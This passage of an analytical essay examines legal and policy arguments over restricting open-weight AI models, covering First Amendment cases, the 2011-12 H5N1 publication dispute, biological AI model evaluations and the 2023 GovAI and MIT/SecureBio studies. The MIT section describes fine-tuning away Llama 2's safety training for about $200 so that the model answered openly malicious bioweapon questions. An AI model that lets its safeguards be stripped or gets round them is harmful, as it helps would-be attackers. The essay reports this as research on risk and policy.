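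The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to hear it. The company's petition (Defense Distributed, 2026) describes a split between the appeals courts over whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when the code shows further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *No. 26-184* (2026), and the justices have not yet announced whether they will hear the case.

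### Britain and tools for making abuse images

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the relevant legal test, allows limits on expression that are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as preventing crime. British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the convention but cannot strike it down.

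The harm is grave, but the offence can apply even if nobody dies. Its scope depends on the purpose of the tool. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight image model to make abuse images has adapted it for that use, while the developer who published the general-purpose original has not, even if many people misuse it. Volokh's exception for information with virtually no lawful use follows similar reasoning. The focus on purpose probably makes the offence easy to reconcile with support for open models in general, but it also means the offence does little about the release of the original model.

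### The case that weights are not expression

Judges have not yet settled how this applies to model weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that nobody uses weights to express ideas to other people. A typical model has billions of them, and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. People mainly use them to instruct a computer how to turn an input into an output, so he classes them with object code rather than source code.

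Rozenshtein also criticizes the reasoning in *Junger*, which protected source code because it is an expressive way to exchange information about programming. He argues that by that standard almost anything would count as speech about itself. In an example he borrows from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, handing someone a padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain how padlocks work, but that does not make padlocks speech.

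Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield extended the argument in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a defence of SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the safety of the most powerful models. They argue that developers build chatbots to produce text on nearly any subject, including claims that neither the developer nor the user believes, so the output is not usually any person's message. In their view, the bill regulated weights because of what the weights make possible, and was no more a restriction on speech than a dry-year ban on outdoor fires that also stops protesters from burning effigies. They would apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and they note that the Supreme Court has counted even preventing petty crime as a substantial government interest.

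The Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected, because it had no evidence about how people used object code to express anything. Mark and Scher, who also think weights are probably unprotected, incorrectly write that the court denied it protection. Evidence of expressive use may exist for weights. The Ninth Circuit was impressed that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and to review each other's work, and AI researchers use published weights to check results and look for flaws. A university laboratory could argue under Krause's test that its release is a scientific communication. Rozenshtein would presumably reply that the weights' function still matters more than their expression, which is plausible for a model with millions of users but less so for a small one that only researchers download.

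He makes some exceptions. He thinks the First Amendment would apply if a developer released weights to protest AI regulation, but that the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. He also accepts that a ban might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's object code. But he argues that most people use models that run on a company's servers and don't need the weights. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, reports that open-weight models are surging in popularity in the United States.

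### The case for strict scrutiny

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, distinguishes a model's weights, which are data, from the algorithms that operate on them, which are instructions. Courts have usually allowed the government to restrict instructions under intermediate scrutiny. A language model's weights, however, represent an enormous body of human writing, which people have selected and arranged so that the model will describe the world in a particular way. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis concludes that a law aimed at making or sharing language models should face strict scrutiny, as a law aimed at an anthology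 would.

He argues that weights don't have to be human-readable to count as speech. People can't read the pits on a compact disc either, and instrumental music gets full protection without having a literal meaning. To show that weights carry a point of view, he imagines one model trained only on Fox News transcripts and another trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

That example is persuasive about laws that target a model's opinions. A government that forbade training on one broadcaster's transcripts would be censoring. But a rule against releasing models that can break into computer networks need not restrict any editorial judgement, since a developer who selects training data is rarely trying to say something about hacking. Corley's program also contained expression, and the Second Circuit upheld the restriction because of what the program did. Paradis gives weights more protection than algorithms,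 while Mark and Scher think algorithms are probably protected and weights probably are not. Both are reasonable readings of the same few cases, which suggests that the cases settle little.

*NetChoice* itself did not decide anything about AI models. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, read the justices' remarks and came away doubting that the First Amendment would do much to stop burdensome AI regulation, as he explained in Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*

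In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) bases a different argument on the audience's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though the First Amendment was not written to protect the Chinese publishers of the magazine at issue. In an earlier case the Court had protected a bookseller because a burden on him would limit what the public could read. Barthold concludes that the outputs of language models are protected whoever or whatever produced them, and that most rules about their content should fail strict scrutiny.

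His paper is about outputs, but the bookseller case could extend to weights. If people can generate text on some subject only with a model they run on their own machines, banning its weights cuts off their access to that text. The argument is weaker where companies offer similar models online. Courts have also not fully accepted that outputs are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit proceed against the chatbot company Character.ai over a teenager's suicide, remarking that the company had not explained why a language model's words were speech. The case, which later settled, concerned liability rather than a ban, but it involved a single death rather than mass casualties.

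### Why the type of harm matters

Each camp may be right about a different danger. When a model attacks a computer network, the harm comes from commands that a machine carries out, which *Corley* does not protect. If a model instead explains how to make a pathogen, the harm depends on a person reading and understanding the text. Mark and Scher expect safety rules on biological weapons to require filtering text by subject, and a court could well call such rules content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

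Biology is therefore an awkward starting point for defending restrictions in court. The danger is easily grave enough to count as a compelling interest, but the restriction looks more like a limit on speech than a rule against hacking tools would. Someone who only wanted a court to uphold limits on open models might do better to cite cyberattacks. The exception is a model trained on biological data instead of language. Paradis limits his argument to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model has only the protection that scientific data generally have.

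### Volokh's warning about "not speech"

A court could avoid both tests by holding that weights are not speech. Volokh feared that a similar shortcut would let courts suppress a chemistry textbook. Under such a holding, a government could ban an open model to prevent plagiarism or to protect an established company from competition, because courts uphold ordinary economic regulation on almost any rational ground. Barthold likewise fears that if model outputs are not speech, officials could dictate what information models may and must give people.

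The reply is that a court can draw the line based on how people use something. Rozenshtein would keep full protection for research papers and human-readable source code, so a ruling against weights would not apply to the textbook. In Lawfare, he and his co-authors also agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. This addresses the most alarming examples, but it does not help a developer whose harmless open model the government wants to restrict for a trivial reason unrelated to opinion. Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm would protect that developer much better.

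Vagle's proposal is to stop waiting for an answer. Whether or not weights are speech, he argues, any system that licenses them should include First Amendment protections. Mark and Scher give similar advice, and list what courts have required of licensing systems for speech:

1. The standards for granting or refusing a licence must be clear.
2. Officials must decide promptly.
3. An applicant must be able to go to court.
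4. The government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

A system with these features could still refuse to license a model over a modest harm, but it could not leave a developer waiting indefinitely for an official's unexplained judgement, which was a large part of what went wrong in *Bernstein*. Current American practice has trouble meeting the first requirement. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models whose framework the Trump administration has not published, so outsiders cannot be sure which models it covers.

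### What the law leaves open

If intermediate scrutiny applies to weights, preventing fraud or the production of abuse images would be an important enough interest to support a restriction. A restriction can survive even strict scrutiny without the threat of a catastrophe. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that bars judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, because the rule protects public confidence in the courts. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let the government bar an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations, without evidence that either was planning an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher see *Holder* as a good precedent for restricting models that could help people make biological weapons, because the government's interest in that case was also in preventing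 future harm.

The Pentagon Papers standard, which requires the government to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, comes closest to a legal severity threshold. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply it to an attempt to classify AI research. They think courts would be more lenient toward a licence requirement for releasing a model, as long as it included procedural safeguards.

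A broad ban would still be hard to defend. A law against all powerful open models, passed to reduce phishing, would burden many harmless users and might well fail even intermediate scrutiny because it fits its purpose poorly. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. But that path could still allow laws aimed at harms less severe than a pandemic. New Jersey's law survived in part because it covers files that can program a printer to make a gun and leaves nearly all other code alone.

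People who think only mass death can justify restricting open models have to defend that threshold as a moral or political choice, because American law does not set it that high. They can reasonably argue that courts have been too quick to let film studios suppress a program, or that a model useful to millions deserves more protection than a file for printing a pistol. The historical claim that a high threshold pushed advocates of restriction towards biology cannot rest on American law either. Volokh's rule would have given them a legal reason to concentrate on nuclear and biological weapons, but courts had already accepted much smaller harms as grounds for restricting code. If a high threshold did influence these advocates, it probably came from the values of the programmers and scientists they hoped to persuade.

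## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011 the US government asked two journals to leave out parts of two papers on bird flu. The journals were free to refuse. Scientists, editors and officials therefore had to decide for themselves how much a possible pandemic should count against open publication, and they published more of their reasoning than governments usually do.

### Open unless classified

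American policy on such papers went back to NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was gathering military technology from American universities, but a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, had found that open science contributed little to the loss of technology. The directive kept the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wanted to control some results had to classify them, and was supposed to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. It could not restrict the publication of unclassified work unless a statute allowed it to.

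The directive set no severity threshold. An agency could classify research for reasons much less grave than mass death, and an unclassified paper could stay open however dangerous it was. The directive also offered no option between secrecy and full publication, although Corson's study had described a grey area in which researchers might voluntarily withhold some results.

This scheme fits biology badly because a peaceful experiment can have a dangerous result that nobody foresaw when applying for the grant. The 2001 mousepox paper, one of Volokh's examples, came from Australian scientists who were looking for a way to control pest mice. They thought it better to publish their findings than to suppress them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mousepox Case Study*, the head of Australia's national research agency consulted the government, which had no objection because the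 work did not violate the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty permits research with a peaceful justification, so complying with it did not mean the paper was safe to publish.

Journalists covered the paper heavily in January 2001 and again after the anthrax letters that October. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some scientists thought the paper gave terrorists a roadmap. Ron Jackson, a co-author, pointed out that four earlier papers had reported similar effects.

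The US government later set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to advise on dual-use research, which can be used for both good and harm. In 2005 the board reviewed two papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. It concluded that the authors should publish openly, according to its *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). A board that considered only the worst plausible harm would probably not have supported publication.

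### Two laboratories and a pause

The virus in the 2011 dispute was H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people. About 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it had died, though doctors may have missed mild cases. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily among mammals.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier's team announced its results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The team wrote in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012) that it left out some details and had consulted staff at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the work. Fouchier submitted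 his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The government then asked NSABB to review both.

The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members explained why in a January 2012 statement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm to be of "unusually high magnitude" and asked whether the knowledge could lead to a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

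The members gave much less attention to probability. They acknowledged that the risk depended on attackers' aims and abilities and on how well prepared the public was, but they did not estimate how likely an attack was. They did consider the benefits of publication, and thought the basic result would be enough to warn the world that such a virus might arise naturally, so withholding the methods would lose little of the benefit.

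On 20 January 2012, 36 flu researchers, including the leaders of both studies, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made the virus more transmissible among mammals. They later extended it. NIH agreed to observe the pause, and both journals held back the papers in the meantime.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva in February to discuss what to do. They read the full and shortened versions under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". Health laboratories in many countries would need the missing details, and nobody had decided who would qualify for access, who would choose them or how they would keep the information confidential. The methods were also well known, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what the editors had removed. The magazine's experts in the hydrogen-bomb case had made a similar argument about its article.

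The group preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. It included people directly involved in the studies, who had obvious reasons to want them published. Its practical objections to redaction were still strong, and they did not depend on playing down the danger of a pandemic.

### Why the board changed its advice

NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supports unrestricted publication unless people could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk to public health. It also makes an exception for risks so great that no amount of benefit could justify them, which amounts to a severity threshold.

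The majority relied mainly on the first exception. It concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. One author had clarified that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air from other ferrets.

The majority had also concluded from new field data that the details would be useful. People who monitor flu in birds, pigs and humans could look for the relevant mutations, and health officials could consider those mutations when choosing vaccine strains. If the United States withheld such information, countries where the virus was circulating might become less willing to cooperate, and everyone else depends on them for virus samples.

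The journals had agreed to consider leaving out data only if health and research laboratories could get them another way. The government had been looking for a secure system for sharing the data selectively since December, but told the board in March that it had not found one. Any redaction would therefore have kept the data from people trying to prevent a pandemic as well as from attackers. The board said such a system was urgently needed and expected other findings soon that would be too dangerous to publish widely.

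The members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarification. The six dissenters thought his paper did enable near-term misuse. They also doubted the benefit of publishing it, because existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They did not claim that a pandemic would be worse than the majority supposed.

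NIH director Francis Collins and the US health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April. The Dutch government reviewed Fouchier's work separately. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The reversal does not clearly show how much severity counts, because the board had changed its view of these particular viruses. It warned that adding information on how to make a virus both lethal and airborne would reopen the question. But a terrible pandemic was still possible. That possibility had been enough to bring two papers before a national advisory board and delay them for months, but it was no longer enough to settle whether to publish them. That decision now depended on how much the papers would help an attacker, how much they would help public health, and whether anyone could share them selectively.

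In November the board set out four attributes of H5N1 research that might call for something other than ordinary publication:

1. The altered virus could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals.
2. The harm could come soon.
3. Vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
4. Misuse would take little further information and only readily available skills and equipment.

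These cover more than the worst case, but they leave out how often anyone is likely to attempt an attack. Volokh's rule for crime-facilitating speech omits this too. The board also thought one attribute could sometimes be decisive, for example if the possible harm was so large that its timing and the ease of misuse mattered less. It came closest to applying that idea in its December 2011 advice, which it withdrew within four months.

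NSABB admitted that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments", so the procedure for making them matters. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) accept that the catastrophic potential of some dual-use research seems to justify censoring it in certain cases, but they worry that regulators will use crude cost-benefit reasoning to censor too much. They recommend borrowing principles and institutional safeguards from free-speech theory. The H5N1 review had some of these safeguards, since the authors could answer questions and the dissenters could publish their reasons, but the security briefing was classified.

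### From controlling papers to controlling funding

By the time a manuscript reaches an editor, the dangerous virus already exists and several people know how to make it. NSABB wanted officials to catch such problems earlier. On 29 March 2012, the day the board reconvened, the government issued a policy requiring regular reviews of federally funded research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. It added rules for research institutions in 2014 and guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017.

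A 2024 policy merging these rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) the delay had no practical reason.

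The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This covers work likely to make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, if the results could have "significant negative societal consequences". NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

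The threshold is well below a pandemic. The policy's examples of significant consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses for an important farm commodity. The policy sets no minimum number of deaths. But an experiment does not have the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would consider that outcome technically possible but highly unlikely. Officials must also weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments.

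A lower threshold is easier to defend here because the measure is milder than a ban on publishing. A scientist who loses a grant can still speak and, in principle, look for private money, though the administration is considering restricting privately funded work too. The policy is cautious on publication itself, suggesting that journals consider stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous work and instructing institutions not to release information that would compromise national security.

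Scientists' reactions were mixed. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would impede the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will leave researchers less sure of what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A threshold of tens of thousands of deaths would be clearer, but much of the research the government now wants to stop would fall below it.

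The policy's rules apply if a scientist proposes to make an agent designed with software. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Largely exempting computational research makes sense if the laboratory is the main obstacle to an attack, but less sense for an open model, since people outside the policy's reach can download it and do the laboratory work themselves.

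### Biological AI models

Biological AI models learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and researchers use them to predict how molecules behave or design new ones. Many developers publish them openly. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose evaluating such models before release and draw explicitly on earlier debates about dual-use research. Most of the authors work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Doni Bloomfield also co-wrote the Lawfare defence of SB 1047.

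They would first test for capabilities that could help someone create a contagious agent able to cause a pandemic in people or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants. Testing a model for every possible biological accident or crime would be very difficult, and the harm from agents that don't spread is limited. They acknowledge that this departs from traditional biosafety, which focuses more on common but less serious accidents.

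They would also test a model's capabilities instead of how much information it has on a list of named pathogens. Biotechnologists can now move traits between organisms, so a list misses dangers that nobody has yet named and can give regulators a false sense of security. Testing capabilities also favors openness, because a model could contain a lot of information about a listed virus without raising any concern, if it didn't help anyone make the virus more dangerous.

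Severity here determines which tests come first, and the results then show whether there is a reason to limit access or modify the model. This is more defensible than a rule that bans whatever might contribute to a pandemic. An earlier version, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), defines the purpose of an assessment as finding out whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of a large-scale outbreak, which makes probability relevant again. But it does not specify how large an increase would justify restriction, the question that divided NSABB in 2012. Scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the worrying capabilities that the later article lists.

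Developers have tried to make open models safer by leaving some data out of training. One academic group excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data of a genomic model. Within weeks, other scientists trained the published model further on such viruses, and Pannu and colleagues conclude that the exclusion did little to reduce the risk. Bengio and colleagues report better results from removing dangerous material before training, but this protects little if anyone can download the missing data and train the model on them. This is the main argument for controlling the most sensitive data as well as the models.

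In 2026, protein-design scientists raised several objections to tighter controls. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* summarises them for a community that develops protein-modelling software. In this account, the largest obstacle to misuse is turning a digital design into something that works. A National Academies report found that AI does not remove the difficulty of making and testing a pathogen, and that scientists lack good data linking genetic sequences to traits such as transmissibility. Laboratory tests of AI-designed variants of harmful proteins had mixed results, and the more complex variants failed. Experiments on whether chatbots help novices have also produced conflicting results.

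Many scientists also think that the models are more useful for defence than for attack, because the same software can help design antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. Badly designed controls could harm poorly funded laboratories most, since they rely on open software to study and counter disease. The WHO group was similarly concerned in 2012 about laboratories that would need the withheld flu data.

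The argument about physical obstacles is a good reason to doubt that a protein model alone would enable an outbreak. It is weaker as a permanent case for openness, because a published model will still be available when laboratory work becomes easier. Pannu and colleagues note that developers are connecting models to automated laboratories. The argument about defence needs evidence of when the benefits would arrive as well as how large they would be, since a treatment that arrives a year after a new pathogen would not prevent the first deaths.

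Society could also control the physical step of obtaining synthetic DNA. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for mandatory screening of online orders for synthetic DNA. Screening applies equally to users of open and closed models and doesn't restrict publication. Pannu and colleagues consider screening essential but insufficient, because an attacker might work in a country that doesn't require it. AI tools can also design variants that get past some screening software.

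Under proposals for tiered access, only vetted researchers could use the most sensitive biological models and data. NSABB wanted much the same arrangement for the flu papers. Such access may be easier to set up for a model than for a paper, because a developer that keeps the weights can withdraw access later. Sensitive training data are harder to control once researchers have their own copies. Someone must still choose who qualifies, and a vetting process designed around rich universities would exclude the laboratories that the protein designers worry about. In 2025, participants at a National Academies workshop were still discussing which criteria to use for weighing the benefits and risks of sharing computational biology, according to the Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity*.

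### Biologists' concerns before open AI models

The idea that a possible pandemic might justify an exception to openness is older than proposals to limit open AI models. It was already part of scientists' arguments about mousepox in 2001 and bird flu in 2011. Most NSABB members were scientists whose own fields depend on open publication, and they looked to precedents in science, especially the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Biosecurity specialists such as Pannu's team could later bring the idea to AI from their own field.

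That history does not show why other people adopted the example. By 2023 the example offered a respectable, well-developed argument that had persuaded scientists to accept some secrecy, which would have made it attractive to anyone looking for a case against open models. Biologists had also focused on the gravest dangers partly because they valued openness. NSABB expected that only a very small share of dual-use research would need restricted publication. A high threshold for secrecy may therefore have shaped the debate within biology long before anyone applied it to AI.

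## The 2023 papers that put biology at the centre of the case against open models

In the autumn of 2023, two groups of researchers brought the argument about dangerous biological knowledge into the debate over open AI models. One group surveyed the risks and benefits of publishing a model's weights, and the other tested whether a published model would help people plan a biological attack. By early November a blogger had criticised the evidence in both papers, and several of their authors had replied. The models they argued about are now obsolete, but the dispute is still useful because both sides had to decide how much a possible pandemic should count against openness when hardly anyone had measured the risk.

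### Extreme risk in the GovAI paper

The survey, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI. They expected this to stop being true of some highly capable models, meaning those that often match or beat people across a broad range of mental tasks. They argued that if the risks of releasing such a model outweighed the benefits, its developer should keep the weights private, at least at first.

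The GovAI paper focuses mainly on "extreme risks", which it defines as risks of significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions. The definition contains no number, but a footnote cites an earlier paper by Toby Shevlane and others that gives thresholds of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. Serious disruption of society and the political order also qualifies. Volokh used the same number of deaths for his exception to free-speech protection. But under the GovAI definition, a cyberattack that closed a country's banks for a month could count as extreme without killing anyone.

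Biology was also only one of several dangers. The paper's survey of malicious uses covers influence operations, surveillance, scams and cyberattacks before it reaches biological and chemical weapons. A shorter list appears in the recommendations, where the authors give examples of models that might be too dangerous to release:

1. models that materially help someone develop biological or chemical weapons
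2. models that enable successful cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure
3. models that are highly effective at manipulating and persuading people.

Weapons have moved from last to first on the list, and scams and surveillance are gone. Child sexual abuse material, which appears earlier in the paper as an existing misuse, is gone too. One would expect these changes if a high regard for openness had filtered out the lesser harms, but manipulation is still on the list, although it doesn't kill anyone directly.

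Much of the paper's argument would stand without biology. When programmers publish ordinary software, defenders usually gain more than attackers do, because attackers would have found many of the flaws anyway, and a patch usually fixes a flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that the balance will tilt towards attackers as models become more capable. Researchers don't understand well how models work internally, so they struggle to find the source of a fault, and their fixes are often partial. Nobody can make users install an updated model, and some will refuse because safety updates often remove abilities. This conclusion applies to hacking at least as well as to pathogens.

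They proposed that developers assess each model before release, rather than face a fixed ban. Developers would consider what a malicious user could turn the model into by fine-tuning, as well as alternatives such as staged release or access for selected researchers. They also proposed that governments enforce such measures through liability, licences or fines where the stakes were high enough.

### A hackathon with two versions of Llama 2

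The experiment came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where jefftk had coworkers. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people in the Boston area. Some knew no biology and others were graduate students in synthetic biology. Each spent one to three hours playing a would-be bioterrorist trying to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus they thought very unlikely to spread widely again, because most people now have some immunity to it.

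Participants questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, a Meta model that was then the largest language model with public weights. The "Base" version had Meta's safety training. Other developers had fine-tuned the "Spicy" version to answer anything, and the researchers trained it further on published virology papers. Training the original had cost Meta an estimated $5 million in computing. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, and the virology training cost about $20.

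The researchers told participants to make their murderous intentions obvious, and 11 of the 17 followed this closely. The instruction was meant to make Base respond as a future model with nearly perfect safeguards would. Llama 2's safeguards were weak enough that a disguised question might get through, but Base almost always refused an openly malicious one. Spicy almost always complied, and all but one of the participants found it much more useful than Base. Nobody obtained everything they would have needed, though one person came very close.

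This shows convincingly that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards for very little money. Comparing Base with Spicy measures the effect of those safeguards, but it does not show how much the model helped, because the study had no group that did the same task with only the internet. The participants could also search the web as they worked, so their results reflect help from both the model and the web. The researchers had used online resources and scientific publications to draw up the checklist for scoring participants.

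Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that a model explains complicated topics in one place and lets people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." They did not claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere. Their argument is plausible, since many people give up on a task that takes a week of reading. But it is a claim about how much easier the model makes the task, which the experiment could have measured with an internet-only group. The paper concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents", which is far more confident than the experiment allowed.

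The authors described themselves as outspoken proponents of transparent technology development and makers of open-source software, and wrote that they "profoundly regret these findings". They argued that "at a certain threshold of destructive power", the predictable misuse of a dual-use technology outweighs the benefits of spreading it. They noted that societies do not hand out nuclear reactors, even though open tinkering might improve them. They thought that current models had arguably not reached the threshold but that future ones would.

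This is direct evidence that some advocates of restriction valued openness and believed that only great destructive power could outweigh it. It is weaker evidence that they focused on biology because of that threshold. Kevin Esvelt, the senior author, had already written about preventing engineered pandemics, and he would probably have studied them whatever he thought of open software.

According to The Decoder's *Open source language models could simplify bioterrorism study finds*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus found the study's result alarming. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought people were overstating such risks and that the real danger was regulation that left AI in the hands of a few corporations.

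### Liability and insurance for catastrophes

Gopal and colleagues did not ask for a ban either. They proposed to make developers pay for catastrophes, as the owners of nuclear power plants do, in roughly these steps:

1. Lawmakers decide what counts as catastrophic, for example a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage equal to some fraction of the toll of Covid-19.
2. A developer who releases a model's weights, or lets someone steal or leak them, becomes liable for any foreseeable catastrophe to which the model contributes, whoever carries it out.
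3. The developer must hold insurance against this liability, and releasing weights without it brings severe criminal penalties.
4. Insurers rely on outside evaluators to test the model. The premium rises with the risk, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe costs nothing to insure.

The proposal uses a severity threshold to determine which harms count, then relies on insurers to calculate the expected harm by estimating how likely they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If a model added a one-in-a-million chance of it each year, a premium that just covered the expected loss would be $1 million a year. If the added chance were one in 10,000, the premium would be $100 million, which would stop almost any free release. Insurers have no record of such events to help them choose between these estimates, so they would have to base the premium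 on expert guesses. Lawmakers could cap insurers' liability, as American law does for nuclear accidents, but the public would then bear the rest of the loss.

The blogger 1a3orn thought the scheme was effectively a ban, and argued that if the government had required catastrophe insurance for open-source software in 1995, developers would never have released 99.9 per cent of it. This overstates the effect of the plan as written, since a text editor could not cause mass death and would cost nothing to insure. But someone would have to pay for the tests showing that software poses no such risk, and a university laboratory or volunteer project might not be able to afford them.

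The scheme also doesn't cover any harm below the threshold. A developer whose model produced abuse images or helped thousands of fraudsters would owe nothing extra. People who accept ordinary misuse as a consequence of openness will see that as a merit, but to anyone else it looks like a strange gap, because these are harms that insurers could price.

### The substitution and blocker principles

The blogger 1a3orn set out the wider critique in *Propaganda or Science*, which starts from the two tests for marginal risk: whether people can easily find the information elsewhere (the substitution principle) and whether a lack of it is what holds attackers back (the blocker principle). 1a3orn followed up every citation about biological risk in the GovAI paper to see whether any passed.

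Some were only background, including papers on chemistry systems built around GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Human experts had given one of these systems 17 specialised tools, and 1a3orn thought anyone able to assemble it would hardly need the language model.

Others were statements by AI companies. Seger and colleagues had cited OpenAI for the claim that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds. In the document they cited, 1a3orn found only that the model had re-engineered some compounds already available online, which is little evidence of an advantage over the internet. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing Anthropic's models, and the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than internet access alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but worried that the risk might become real within two or three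 years. 1a3orn rated this the best evidence in the set but complained that nobody outside the company could see the data.

The remaining citations were to research papers, including an overview whose author called the risks "still largely speculative". The only experiment among them was an earlier one by Esvelt and others, in which students without graduate scientific training used chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. Like the later hackathon, it had no group that used only a search engine. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had nevertheless cited it to support the claim that AI would increase the number of people able to commit bioterrorism.

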